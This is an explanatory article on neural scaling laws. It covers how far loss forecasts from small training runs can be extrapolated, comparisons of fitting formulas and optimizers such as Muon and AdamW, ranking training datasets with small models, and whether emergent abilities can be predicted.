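The final test used models eight times as large as the largest ones in the fit, with about 64 times the compute. Extrapolating much further is risky. When Lourie and colleagues fitted the formula to several independent samples of 128 runs, the curves agreed near the data, but the estimates of the irreducible error, E, varied widely. For a large enough model, the other two terms in the formula are almost zero, so the forecast is little more than an estimate of E.

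Forecast errors would grow with the distance extrapolated even if researchers knew E exactly. They could then subtract E from each loss and fit a straight line to the logarithms of the remainders. Lourie and colleagues use a standard regression result to calculate how much each measurement affects such a forecast. Suppose the fit uses four model sizes, each double the last, and the target is three doublings beyond the largest. If the remainder for the largest fitted model is 1% too high, the forecast remainder is about 1.6% too high. If the remainder for the smallest is 1% too high, the forecast is about 1.1% too low, because the line becomes steeper. Errors in the two middle sizes matter less.

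If the fitted models have 4 to 34 million parameters, a target of about a trillion parameters would be 15 doublings beyond the largest. The same 1% errors would then shift the forecast by about 5.2% and 4.7%. An experimenter can reduce these errors by spending more of the tuning budget on the smallest and largest fitted models.

*Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) points out that estimating E from the same runs adds uncertainty, and that a change in the data or the training procedure can alter the curve itself. A margin of error calculated from the small runs doesn't account for such a change. For example, if a developer runs out of good text and has to train the large model on worse text, the old curve may no longer apply.

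### Why formulas that fit equally well can disagree

Hoffmann's formula assumes that a larger model lowers the loss by the same amount whether it has a little text or a lot. Videau and colleagues estimated from existing runs how the benefit of a larger model changes with the amount of text, and found that increasing both together lowers the loss more than this formula allows. The 2020 formula of Kaplan and colleagues did include an interaction between size and data, but it was less flexible in other ways. Videau and colleagues combined the two approaches in what they call the Skaling law:

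L = E + (A/N^α + B/D^β)^k

If k is 1, this is Hoffmann's formula. If k is below 1, increasing the model's size helps more when it is trained on more text. Within the fitted range, both formulas closely matched held-out results from Meta's runs. Hoffmann's formula explained 99.2% of the variation in loss and the Skaling law explained 99.8%. But the fitted irreducible error was 1.75 with Hoffmann's formula and 1.14 with the Skaling law, for which k was 0.31.

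With the average constants that Videau and colleagues report, one can calculate both forecasts for models trained on 20 tokens per parameter:

| Parameters | Loss by Hoffmann's formula | Loss by the Skaling law |
|---|---|---|
| 300 million | 3.07 | 3.07 |
| 1 billion | 2.64 | 2.64 |
| 10 billion | 2.17 | 2.07 |
| 100 billion | 1.95 | 1.72 |
| 1 trillion | 1.85 | 1.51 |

The first two sizes are within the range of the fitted runs, where the formulas agree to two decimal places. They disagree beyond that range because, over a limited range of sizes, a loss that falls quickly towards a high floor looks much like one that falls slowly towards a low floor. None of the runs was large enough for the loss to level off, so the data could not show which description was right. Fitting the Skaling law to another set of runs, Farseer, gave a value of just 0.03 for E, the floor. Videau and colleagues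 warn against reading this as evidence that the loss has almost no floor.

Farseer tested the formulas on runs larger than any used to fit them. The table gives each formula's average percentage error for runs within the fitted range and for runs with larger models and more text. One of the formulas, also called Farseer, is more complicated, with nine fitted constants instead of five or six.

| Formula | Meta runs, within range | Meta runs, far outside | Farseer runs, within range | Farseer runs, far outside |
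|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann | 0.81% | 5.17% | 0.77% | 2.46% |
| Farseer | 1.66% | 3.98% | 1.73% | 2.43% |
| Skaling | 0.33% | 0.70% | 0.41% | 2.31% |

On the Meta runs, the Skaling law was much more accurate than Hoffmann's formula far outside the range, with an error of 0.70% compared with 5.17%. By Kaplan's exponent for compute, the larger error corresponds to a factor of about 2.7 in compute, and the smaller to only about 15%. But this result rests on three large runs. On seven large Farseer runs, the Skaling law was barely better. On Hoffmann's original measurements, Hoffmann's formula was slightly more accurate for the largest models, with an average error of 1.16% compared with 1.28%, although the difference was well within the variation between repeated fits. The Skaling law is promising, but it is not clearly better on every set of runs.

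The Skaling law's advantage over Hoffmann's formula was greatest when the fit used only runs that needed little compute, either small models trained on varying amounts of text or models of varying size trained on little text. Using only these runs cut the compute for the Meta runs to about a fifth. The error far outside the fitted range rose to 14.63% for Hoffmann's formula but only to 1.15% for the Skaling law. With so few runs, the forecast for large models trained on a lot of text depends almost entirely on how the formula combines model size and amount of text.

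The formulas also imply different ways to divide a compute budget between model size and training data. For a run of 2 × 10²⁵ operations, the optimal ratio is about 380 tokens per parameter with Hoffmann's formula and 20 to 40 with the Skaling law, when both are fitted to the Farseer data. A developer would train a model with about 94 billion parameters at a ratio of 380, and about 330 billion at a ratio of 30. The largest run in the fitted data used about 4 × 10²¹ operations, so these figures extrapolate by a factor of about 5,000. The formulas may not differ in the same direction on other data. The Skaling law's optimal ratio falls as compute grows when the law is fitted to the Farseer data, but rises when it is fitted to the Meta runs.

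### Comparing the fitting methods

*ScAn-Bench* (2026) compares existing methods, including ways of choosing which small runs to do, whereas Videau and colleagues tested a formula of their own. It trained more than 1,000 language models and more than 1,000 models that match pictures with captions, then fitted a program that estimates in seconds how any similar run would turn out. This made it possible to test many combinations of methods at 20 times the largest compute in the fit.

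No combination was best in every case. Hoffmann's formula usually forecast the loss better than a simple power law like Kaplan's, largely because it includes a term for irreducible error. But with one way of choosing the runs, the power law was more accurate for language models.

Hoffmann's formula was less reliable for choosing model size. Different sets of constants can give nearly the same losses but imply different best sizes. The formula failed badly on models for pictures and captions because it relied on the estimate C ≈ 6ND, which does not hold for them. A power law fitted directly to the best sizes at smaller budgets did better, provided the small runs covered the possibilities systematically. One search method found good models early by concentrating on promising settings, but its runs covered too narrow a range for this power law to predict the best size of a larger model.

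These rankings are based on estimated results for the target runs. In a check on language models, half of the estimates were within about 0.01 of the true loss, but a few were far off. The rankings changed little with a different estimating program, so they are less likely to be the result of one program's mistakes.

Several other groups have tested forecasts on runs they left out of the fit. In particle physics, *Predict before you train* (2026) fitted a law to 136 combinations of model size and compute, trying several learning rates for each. It then predicted the loss of five models trained afterwards with up to 113 times the largest compute in the fit. The average error was 0.26%, and the largest was 0.66%.

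*Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) fitted a law to language models with 14 and 30 million parameters and tested it on models with 60 to 600 million. The typical error was about 5% on the fitted runs and about 8% on the larger models, which the paper describes as a clean transfer. By Kaplan's exponent, an 8% error corresponds to nearly a fivefold difference in compute. The test was demanding, since some models were trained on the same text 64 times, but a forecast this rough would be of little use for choosing between two similar designs.

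### What a larger run can decide

A larger run that researchers leave out of the fit can show that a formula is wrong. With Meta's constants, for example, Hoffmann's formula and the Skaling law differ by about 0.10 at ten billion parameters, so a well-tuned run of that size can distinguish between them. If the run turns out worse than both forecasts, the cause may be poor hyperparameters rather than a fault in either formula.

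The larger run is a fair test only if researchers have not used it to choose the formula. Someone who tries ten formulas and keeps the one that best predicts one run should expect larger errors on the next run. Lourie and colleagues avoided this by using the middle sizes to make their decisions and testing on the largest only at the end.

A successful test also doesn't show that a formula will work far beyond the tested range. *Beyond the Log-Linear Frontier* (2026) fitted two formulas to Hoffmann's runs with up to 4 billion parameters, then tested them on larger ones. A power law was off by 1.34% on average, and a quadratic function of the logarithms of model size and data was off by 0.79%. But a quadratic curve that flattens as it falls must eventually turn upward, so far enough out it would predict that larger models trained on more text do worse.

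Lourie and colleagues ran into this limit when they compared two versions of the transformer that differ in where they place the normalization layers, which keep the numbers passing through the network at a manageable size. The original 2017 design put each layer after a block of calculations (*post-norm*). A later version put it before the block (*pre-norm*), which made training more stable. A 2019 study found pre-norm better in most settings but post-norm better for translation between languages with plentiful data. A theoretical analysis largely settled the question in 2020 by explaining why pre-norm trains more smoothly.

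Lourie and colleagues tested whether small runs could have given the answer. They trained both versions with 4, 34 and 134 million parameters, fitted the formula to the two smaller sizes and checked it at the largest. At each of the smaller sizes, they tried 128 settings for pre-norm and more than 500 for post-norm, because post-norm was harder to tune. The whole experiment used about as much computing power as five runs with a billion parameters.

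Pre-norm did better than post-norm over the range of sizes tested. Fitting the curves with a separate irreducible error for each version implied that post-norm would eventually do better at larger sizes, while fitting them with the same irreducible error for both implied that pre-norm would stay ahead. The two fits predicted the results at 134 million parameters about equally well, so the larger runs gave no good reason to prefer either.

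If the irreducible error E reflects only how unpredictable the text is, it should be the same for both versions, regardless of where the normalization layers are. But fitted values of E also include the effects of imperfect training and of a formula that is only approximately right, and these effects may differ between the two versions. Lourie and colleagues chose pre-norm because it was easier to tune and did better where the curves were most reliable. These are sensible reasons, and the choice agrees with current practice. However, they already knew which version the field had adopted, so the case is weaker evidence than a correct choice made in advance would have been. Testing the forecast that post-norm eventually outperforms pre-norm would require training well-tuned versions of both at a size where the two ways of fitting give clearly different predictions.

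## Can small tests pick the better of two methods?

Lourie and colleagues could not tell from their fitted curves whether pre-norm and post-norm transformers have a *crossover*, a scale at which the better of two methods becomes the worse. Anyone who chooses between methods from small tests is betting that no crossover lies between the test scale and the target scale.

A lead in loss is hard to interpret because a 2% lower loss may save a lot of compute or very little. Researchers therefore convert the lead into a *compute-equivalent gain*, the factor by which a new method cuts the compute needed to match an old one. If the old method needs compute C to reach some loss and the new one needs C/f, the gain is f. A gain of 2 means the new method needs half the compute, and a gain below 1 means it needs more. Earlier studies usually gave a single number for this gain. *On the Origin of Algorithmic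 Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025, later revised) treats it as a function of C, because the same change may cut compute by a larger factor at one scale than at another.

### A worked crossover

Suppose the reducible loss, the part above the irreducible error, is c^−0.10 for the old method and 1.05 × c^−0.12 for the new one, where c is the compute of a run as a multiple of the test budget. In the test, where c = 1, the new method looks 5% worse. But its loss falls faster as compute grows, and the two methods are level when c^0.02 = 1.05, which gives c = 1.05⁵⁰, or about 11 times the test budget.

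To find the gain f, we set the new method's loss with compute C/f equal to the old method's loss with compute C. This gives f of about 0.67 × C^(1/6), where C is measured in multiples of the test budget. At the test budget, the gain is 0.67, so the new method needs 1.5 times as much compute to match the old one. At 10,000 times that budget, the gain is about 3.1, so the new method needs less than a third as much compute as the old one.

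This all depends on the new method's exponent of 0.12, which the experimenter has to estimate from small runs. If the true value is 0.11, the crossover moves to 1.05¹⁰⁰, or about 130 times the test budget. If it is 0.10, the same as the old method's, the new method stays 5% worse at every scale.

| Compute, in test budgets | Gain if the exponent is 0.12 | Gain if it is 0.11 | Gain if it is 0.10 |
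|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| 10 | 0.98 | 0.79 | 0.61 |
| 100 | 1.43 | 0.98 | 0.61 |
| 10,000 | 3.09 | 1.48 | 0.61 |

An experimenter could try to tell these cases apart by adding a run with a tenth of the test budget. The predicted reducible loss of that run differs by 2.3% between exponents of 0.11 and 0.12. If reducible loss is a third of the total, that difference is about 0.8% of the total loss, and a slightly wrong learning rate in one of the runs could easily hide it.

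### A gain that grows with scale

In 2024, Ho and colleagues analysed hundreds of language models and concluded that better algorithms had cut the compute needed for a given performance by a factor of 22,000 between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues looked for the improvements behind this figure with *ablations*, experiments that replace or remove one component of a system to see how much worse the system gets.

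The experiments started from a modern transformer with 3.6 million parameters. Using pre-norm instead of post-norm gave a gain of 1.87. Training with AdamW, a version of the Adam algorithm, gave a gain of 1.67 over a simpler algorithm that doesn't adapt the step size for each parameter. A newer way of representing word order gave 1.44, and most other changes gave less.

Multiplying the separate gains, including the one from adopting the transformer, gives a predicted total of 21.7. But when Gundlach and colleagues compared the complete modern system with the kind of network that preceded it, the gain was only 7.9. Ablations can exaggerate how much a modern component contributes, because the older part that replaces it may not fit the rest of the system. The researchers suggest an analogy with putting a Model T engine into a modern car, which might then run worse than a complete Model T. Including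 other researchers' estimates for better data, better ways of splitting text into tokens and a design called mixture of experts brings the total to about 76, still 290 times too small.

Gundlach and colleagues then tested whether the gain depends on scale. Before the transformer, the leading language models were LSTMs (long short-term memory networks), which read a text one token at a time and carry forward a running summary. A transformer can refer directly back to any earlier token. They trained LSTMs with 1.6 to 20.5 million parameters and transformers with 1.6 to 29 million, subtracted an irreducible error of 1.9 from the losses, and fitted a power law to each type of model. The exponent for compute was 0.067 for the LSTMs and 0.093 for the transformers. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a loss of 5.3, and 29 times as much to reach 4.4. With these exponents,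 the gain nearly doubles with every tenfold increase in the LSTM's compute.

The other change whose value depends on scale was the switch from Kaplan's to Hoffmann's way of dividing compute between model size and text. By Gundlach and colleagues' formula, the gain from this switch is only a factor of about 1.07 at 10¹⁸ operations but 3.7 at 1.3 × 10²², their figure for the compute of a notable model in 2023. At that budget, they estimate a gain of 352 from replacing LSTMs with transformers and 2.6 from all the changes that don't depend on scale. Together, the three gains multiply to about 3,360. They compare the gains by their logarithms, and by that measure the two scale-dependent changes make up 88% of the total.

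The argument that small experiments miss most of the gain relies on extrapolating from small experiments. The largest transformer in the fit took roughly 2 × 10¹⁷ operations to train, so the estimate for 2023 extends the curves by a factor of about 65,000 in computation. Gundlach and colleagues tested how the result changes if the difference between the two exponents is 25% smaller or larger. If the curves keep their measured values at 10¹⁶ operations, the total gain ranges from 485-fold to 35,860-fold. The two scale-dependent changes account for most of the gain throughout this range, so that finding is more certain than the size of the total.

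Their estimate also depends on how well they tuned the LSTMs. They tried a range of learning rates for both designs and confirmed that LSTMs with two layers did worse than those with one. But they acknowledge that a more thorough search might find settings that let LSTMs scale better, since researchers took years to learn how to scale transformers. They also found that a single setting can make a large difference. A widely cited LSTM recipe uses dropout, which randomly switches off some units during training. Leaving it out lowered the loss of a small LSTM from 6.5 to 5.9. On the LSTMs' fitted curve, the same improvement would take about eight times the compute, which is as large as the whole gain they measured for small modern systems.

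Gundlach and colleagues add that they ran no experiments on datasets, took the figure for mixture of experts from other studies, and don't know which developers followed Kaplan's advice. Their total is 6.5 times smaller than the estimate they set out to explain, and they cite a critic who thinks that estimate is about ten times too high. So the rough agreement between the two figures only weakly supports their account.

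They warn that some methods may lose in small tests and win at larger scales, as in the worked example. The transformer is a milder case, because a small test would have correctly picked it over the LSTM but underestimated its advantage. It was already well ahead in models of a few million parameters.

The choice of baseline also affects how fast progress appears to be. Suppose developers train mixture-of-experts transformers with more compute each year. The gain over LSTMs grows by about 63% a year, while the gain over ordinary transformers stays at a factor of about 2.

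### Gains that seem to shrink

Studies of *optimizers* have found the opposite pattern. An optimizer is the rule for how far to move each parameter at each training step. AdamW, the usual choice, sizes each parameter's change separately. Muon, a newer optimizer, treats the weights between two layers as a matrix (a table of numbers) and evens out the change to them so that a few patterns of weights don't dominate the change. Muon takes more calculation at each step but usually lowers the loss more.

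Inventors of new optimizers have often claimed that their methods train language models 1.4 to 2 times as fast as AdamW. In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025) tested AdamW and ten alternatives on models with 130 million to 1.2 billion parameters, trained on one to eight times the 20 tokens per parameter that Hoffmann's work suggests. They found that many earlier comparisons had used a poorly tuned AdamW. Several had adopted settings from GPT-3, and changing only the learning rate made AdamW up to twice as fast for a model with 100 million parameters. Some claims of doubled speed may therefore be due only to a weak baseline.

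For the smaller models, Wen and colleagues tuned every optimizer by changing one hyperparameter at a time, keeping any change that lowered the loss by more than 0.003, and repeating this until no change did. They then measured each rival's speed by calculating how many tokens AdamW would need to match it. No rival was more than 1.4 times as fast as AdamW. Muon's advantage fell from about 1.3 or 1.4 times for the smallest models to about 1.1 times at 1.2 billion parameters, where Muon no longer improved the average score on ten tests of knowledge and reasoning. A scaling law fitted to 16 runs predicted that Muon would be slightly worse than AdamW at 7 billion parameters.

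They also found that rankings changed at a fixed model size. Muon was the best optimizer when models were trained on up to four times Hoffmann's amount of text, but two related methods overtook it at eight times. Rankings could also change within a run, because some methods improve quickly at first and then level off, while others catch up as the learning rate falls towards the end. An experimenter who stops both runs halfway to save compute may therefore choose the worse method.

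Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales*, argued that Muon's advantage probably shrank because of how researchers chose the settings for large models. They tuned each optimizer on a model with 190 million parameters. For larger models, they adjusted the learning rate by maximal update parametrization and made the *weight decay*, a slight shrinking of all the weights at every step, inversely proportional to the model's width. Muon's gain then stayed near 1.4 up to 1.4 billion parameters. The gain quickly disappeared when they left both settings unchanged, and it fell below 1.1 for the largest model when they used a rule that works well for AdamW.

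This may explain much of the disagreement. Wen and colleagues adjusted only Muon's learning rate as models grew, because their smaller runs suggested that its other settings could stay the same. They checked their forecast of the best settings with a full search at 1.2 billion parameters, but only for AdamW. Qiu and colleagues tried doubling and halving every optimizer's learning rate and weight decay on their largest models, and found no improvement. They caution that the two studies differ in too many ways to fully reconcile their results.

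The disputed difference between gains of 1.4 and 1.1 is only about 1.2% of the loss, using Kaplan's exponent for compute. Slightly worse settings for one optimizer at the largest size would be enough to make a constant gain appear to shrink.

Later work supports the idea that how researchers control the size of the weights matters. In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II* (2026), Wen, Dang and colleagues replaced weight decay with a rule that keeps the overall size of each weight matrix constant. At 1.2 billion parameters, ordinary Muon was again only about 10% faster than AdamW, but Muon with the new rule was 20–30% faster, and its lead grew with longer training. The modified version also beat AdamW at 8 billion parameters, but the researchers chose the settings for both runs by hand, and the result doesn't test the earlier forecast for ordinary Muon.

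Tuning the baseline can reverse how a method's advantage appears to change with model size. *Tune the Baseline First* (2026) compared ordinary Muon with a version that uses a different schedule for weight decay. When ordinary Muon was untuned, the new version's advantage looked about ten times too large. The advantage also shrank as models grew, because the untuned settings happened to suit larger models better. After tuning, a small advantage remained, and it grew with model size. This trend rests on only three model sizes, the largest of which uses 15 million parameters per token, and two of the three had only one run per setting.

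### Ranking training datasets

Measuring how often small tests pick the winner requires comparing many methods. Magnusson, Tai and colleagues (2025) did this for training datasets in *DataDecide*. They prepared 25 datasets by mixing and filtering collections of web pages, code and other text. On each one they trained models of 14 sizes, from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, with 100 tokens per parameter and three random starting points per size, for 1,050 models in all. They took the average score of a dataset's three 1-billion-parameter models on ten multiple-choice tests as the true measure of its quality.

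The 25 datasets form 300 pairs. Tests on models with 150 million parameters identified the better dataset in about 80% of the pairs and were wrong in the other 60 or so. Guessing would be right in 50%. Each test run used about 2% of the compute needed for a run with a billion-parameter model.

Magnusson and colleagues also tried eight ways of fitting curves to results from models of several sizes and extrapolating them. None gave better decisions for the same compute than ranking the datasets at one size. Extrapolation can predict a crossover, where the dataset that is worse at small sizes becomes better at larger ones, and a ranking at one size can't, but extrapolation also introduces errors. The curves for different datasets did cross frequently, though it was hard to tell real crossovers from random variation between runs.

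That variation alone can produce many wrong choices. Suppose one dataset is truly better by 1 percentage point, and each run's score varies randomly with a standard deviation of 1 point. With one run on each dataset, the worse one scores higher about 24% of the time. Averaging three runs on each reduces this to about 11%. If the true difference is 3 points, one run on each gives the wrong order less than 2% of the time. So many of the wrong choices are probably between datasets of similar quality, where a mistake matters little.

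The way experimenters score the small models also matters. On a hard test, small models may get almost every question wrong, so their scores hardly differ. But one model may still give the correct answers a higher probability than another does, even if it ranks other answers first. Using these probabilities, experimenters could correctly predict more than 80% of the comparisons on several tests, including two programming tests, from tiny models that used 0.01% of the target compute. This didn't work for two mathematics tests.

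These results cover one ratio of text to parameters and a modest increase in model size, and many of the datasets are variants of one another. Comparing datasets may also be easier than comparing optimizers, because each optimizer needs its own hyperparameters, while Magnusson and colleagues used the same ones for every dataset at a given model size.

### Which rankings have held up

The transformer's lead over the LSTM has held through the largest increase in scale, from models with a few million parameters to today's leading language models. Nobody knows how large the lead is now, because nobody trains well-tuned LSTMs of that size.

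Muon has also kept its lead over AdamW in models well above 7 billion parameters, the approximate size at which Wen and colleagues forecast that the lead would vanish. *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (2026) reports that Muon reached a lower loss than AdamW in a model with 72 billion parameters, about 8 billion of which are active for each token. Muon processed twice as much text per step in that run, so the optimizer was not the only difference. *Scaling Muon for Diffusion Transformers* (2026) found that, in models that generate their output by removing noise, Muon had a lower loss than AdamW after the same number of steps at all four sizes tested, from 1.3 to 15 billion parameters. Neither study repeated Wen's set-up, but both make a general crossover near 7 billion parameters unlikely.

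It is less certain whether Muon's gain is constant. *On the Optimizer Dependence of Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) points out that if Muon changes the exponent, forecasts based on AdamW may underestimate how much Muon users benefit from scale. *Improving Neural Network Training by Decoupling the Magnitude and Direction* (2026) found almost the same exponent for both optimizers, about 0.05, and a gain of 1.55 for Muon. But it assumed an irreducible error of zero because its runs could not determine the true value, and a different assumption could change the exponents.

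Most of the claims that have not held up rested on faulty comparisons. The doubled speeds reported for several optimizers came largely from a weak baseline. Unequal tuning probably explains much of the apparent decline in Muon's gain, because settings that suited AdamW at larger sizes did not suit Muon. Kaplan's advice on model size came from distorted small runs, and the forecast that AdamW would overtake Muon relied on too narrow a range of sizes. None of these cases shows a well-tuned method that clearly won across several sizes and then lost at a larger one. But researchers rarely train the losing method at full size, so they would seldom discover such a reversal.

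The ranking of two methods can also reverse without any change in scale, depending on how they are compared. In *Scaling Muon for Diffusion Transformers*, AdamW reached the same intermediate losses in fewer hours than Muon at every size, because each of its steps takes less time. *When Does Muon Actually Win?* (2026) compared the two optimizers on two small language models and two image classifiers. Muon did better in all 20 comparisons with equal data, but AdamW did better on language with equal training time. Muon was also harder to tune. A setting picked at random fell short of the best result by an expected 13.7% for Muon and 7.5% for AdamW. A developer who can do only one large run might therefore reasonably choose AdamW, even if Muon would do better with ideal settings.

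## Can abilities and failures that appear only in large systems be foreseen?

A developer who correctly forecasts a model's loss may still not know what the model will be able to do, because most of the tokens that count towards the average loss have little to do with any particular ability. Suppose one token in 100,000 is the answer to a sum, and a larger model gives these answers a probability of 90%, up from 10% in a smaller model. The loss on those tokens falls by ln 9, or about 2.2, but the average loss falls by only 0.00002, which is too small a change for any loss forecast to show.

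Researchers usually measure abilities with tests, and the way these are scored also makes results hard to forecast. In a multiple-choice test, the model's answer is the option to which it gives the highest probability. Suppose a small model gets a question right by giving the correct option 4% and the wrong ones 2%, 1% and 1%, with the rest spread over words that aren't among the options. A larger model gives the correct option 8% but one wrong option 10%, so it gets the question wrong, even though its loss on the correct answer is better (2.5 instead of 3.2). Forecasting the score therefore requires forecasting the probabilities of the wrong options too.

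*Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) measured this effect in five families of models on twelve multiple-choice tests. For each question, it calculated the correlation between training compute and the models' results. On a set of hard school science questions, the correlation between compute and the logarithm of the correct answer's probability was above 0.75 for about 90% of questions. When that probability was measured relative to the other options, the correlation was above 0.75 for only about 40%. Marking each answer as right or wrong weakened the correlation further.

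### Abrupt abilities and harsh scoring

As models grow, some test scores stay at the level of guessing and then rise steeply. Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, called an ability *emergent* if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. They concluded that nobody can predict such an ability simply by extrapolating the performance of smaller models. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives multi-step reasoning and specialised coding tasks as examples. If Wei and colleagues are right, a larger model might also acquire a dangerous ability without warning.

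Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that scoring without partial credit creates many of these jumps. Suppose a problem takes ten steps, a model gets each step right with probability p, and the answer counts only if all ten are right. If mistakes at different steps are independent, the model solves the problem with probability p¹⁰.

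| Chance of getting each step right | Average number of wrong steps | Chance of getting all ten right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 5 | 0.1% |
| 0.70 | 3 | 3% |
| 0.80 | 2 | 11% |
| 0.90 | 1 | 35% |
| 0.95 | 0.5 | 60% |
| 0.99 | 0.1 | 90% |

When a model's accuracy per step rises from 0.80 to 0.95, its success rate on ten-step problems jumps from 11% to 60%, even though the average number of wrong steps falls steadily. Small tests make the jump look even sharper. A model with an accuracy of 0.5 per step solves about one such problem in 1,000, so it will probably score zero on a test of 200, and the experimenter may conclude that it lacks the ability.

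Schaeffer and his co-authors checked this explanation on arithmetic problems with four versions of GPT-3, which had 350 million to 175 billion parameters. The jumps appeared when they required every digit of the answer to be correct, but performance improved smoothly with size when they counted the wrong digits in the same answers. With many more test problems, even the smallest model scored above chance when every digit had to be correct. They then looked at BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests on which other researchers had reported emergent abilities. Two of its 39 scoring rules accounted for more than 92% of the reported cases. One requires an exact match with the correct answer, and the other gives credit only if the model assigns the highest probability to the correct option.

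They also produced artificial jumps in image networks whose accuracy improved smoothly, for example by giving a network credit only if it recognised every digit in a set of several. They pointed out that some jumps may also be due to chance. BIG-Bench has at least 220 tasks, about 40 scoring rules and about ten families of models, so a few of the some 88,000 possible combinations would probably show a jump even if nothing unusual had happened.

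If this explanation is right, forecasters can measure p in small models, extrapolate it to a large model, and use the result to calculate the large model's score.

### What harsh scoring leaves unexplained

The calculation depends on mistakes being independent, which Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo acknowledge is not true. Suppose a model gets 80% of all steps right but makes all its mistakes in the one fifth of problems that it misunderstands. It then solves 80% of the problems, not 11%. A forecaster therefore needs to know how mistakes cluster as well as how common they are, and the clustering may change as models grow. Schaeffer and his colleagues also say that they have not ruled out real emergent abilities, only shown that some reported ones appear to be products of the analysis.

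Some jumps in performance remain under gentler scoring. *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (Snell, Wallace and colleagues, 2024) reports jumps on two widely used tests, MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) and CommonsenseQA, even when models are scored by the probability they assign to the correct answer. The paper adds that the harsher score is what matters in many practical settings. For example, a program may be useless if a single line is faulty.

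Scoring also doesn't easily explain why models of the same size can differ completely. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) describes a finding by Zhao and colleagues that, on many tasks, some models reliably succeed and others fail entirely, depending on the random weights they started training with. Success becomes more common at larger sizes. The paper examined models with 14 to 410 million parameters, using ten random starts for each size. It found that abilities appeared suddenly during training, when a model learned the attention patterns a task requires, which determine the earlier words it draws on at each point.

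This randomness can hide an ability from anyone who trains only one small model. Suppose 10% of small models learn a task and 90% of large ones do. Someone who trains one small model will miss the ability nine times out of ten, while someone who trains ten has a 65% chance of seeing it at least once. The average success rate over many runs may rise gradually with model size even though each run either succeeds or fails. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026) makes the stronger claim that one can forecast emergence in an individual run, with a margin of error.

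### How many tasks follow a predictable curve

Forecasts can fail for reasons other than abrupt jumps. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined results that Gadre and colleagues published for 46 tasks. They plotted each task's score against the models' loss and checked whether a simple transformation of the loss, such as taking its exponential, put the points close to a straight line. It did for 18 tasks (39%).

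Lourie, Hu and Cho sorted the other 28 tasks into five groups. On some tasks, scores got worse as the loss improved, which researchers call *inverse scaling*. On others, scores rose and fell, varied widely from model to model, or showed no trend. In the last group, scores stayed flat and then climbed steeply, as in the reported cases of emergence. The paper gives no numerical cut-off for a close fit, so another reader might classify some tasks differently. The 39% describes one set of tasks and models, not the chance that a forecast of a new ability will succeed.

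The same task can belong to different groups in different studies. Ten of the tasks also appear in the work of Magnusson and colleagues on training datasets. CommonsenseQA scores rose and fell in Gadre's results but followed a clean curve in Magnusson's, where the questions had a different number of answer options. Scores on BoolQ, a test of yes-or-no questions, showed a trend in Gadre's results but not in Magnusson's, because the losses of Magnusson's models covered too narrow a range.

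The text used to measure loss can also change which models seem to improve sooner. Lourie, Hu and Cho compared models trained on two text collections, RedPajama and C4, using a test of questions about a passage. The RedPajama models seemed to improve sooner than the C4 models when loss was measured on C4, but later when it was measured on computer code. The researchers suggest that better methods may eventually make more tasks predictable. Until then, they advise investigators to check for a regular trend in their own setting before relying on one.

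### Equal loss, equal abilities

Loss is a much better guide for comparing models that already exist. In *LLMs on the Line*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025) analysed more than 6,000 snapshots of language models saved during training. They found that models trained on the same text to the same loss perform very similarly on other tasks. Model size, learning rate and the length of text a model can take in at once made almost no difference. Even switching from transformers to Mamba, a design that carries forward a running summary of the text, had little effect.

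Changing the training text had a large effect. Two of their models were transformers with 417 million parameters, one trained on C4 and the other on FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages. Both had an average loss of 3.58 on five general collections of text. But on the correct answers to five tests, the C4 transformer had an average loss of 4.78 and the FineWeb-Edu transformer 4.04. A Mamba model of about the same size, also trained on C4, had losses close to the C4 transformer's, at 3.61 on the general text and 4.75 on the test answers.

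This is consistent with the finding that most tasks don't follow a predictable curve, because one can know that two models will behave alike without knowing how either will behave. Two pans of water at the same temperature and pressure behave alike, but someone who had never heated water above 90 °C could not tell from this that it boils at 100 °C. Similarly, two models may both acquire an ability when their loss falls to 1.8, but tests on models with a loss of 2.0 may give no sign of it.

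Mayilvahanan and colleagues measured the loss on correct answers, which leaves out the probabilities of wrong options, while Lourie, Hu and Cho measured the score on each task. In one case, a Mamba model's loss on the science questions closely followed the expected curve, even though the model never scored better than guessing. So "equal abilities" here means similar losses on the correct answers, which makes similar scores likely but doesn't guarantee them.

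The correspondence between loss and abilities helps in choosing between methods. If a new method reaches the same loss as an old one with half the compute, on the same training text, its users can expect roughly the abilities the old method would give with twice the compute, without having to forecast what those abilities are. Lourie and colleagues relied on this when they used loss to choose between pre-norm and post-norm transformers.

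A very unusual method could change how loss translates into accuracy. Mayilvahanan and colleagues cite a training procedure that does this by starting with a shallow network and gradually adding layers. To check for such a change, an inventor can train two small models to the same loss, one with the new method and one with the old, and compare their test results. A difference would be a warning, but if both models are still guessing on a test, their equal scores don't show how they will compare later.

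### Finding a threshold with fine-tuned models

Snell and colleagues tried to predict an ability from models that don't yet show it. They used *fine-tuning*, which is further training on examples of a particular task, instead of only putting a few examples in the prompt, the text a user gives the model. They found that fine-tuned models start to score above chance at a higher loss, when they are still weaker in general, and that fine-tuning on more examples raises that loss further.

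An experimenter can therefore fine-tune weak models on, say, 4,000, 2,000, 1,000 and 500 examples and find the loss at which the ability appears each time. This threshold, E, follows the formula E = k(log D)^α + C, where D is the number of examples and k, α and C are constants fitted to the results. Setting D to the small number of examples in an ordinary prompt gives a forecast of the loss at which larger models will show the ability without fine-tuning.

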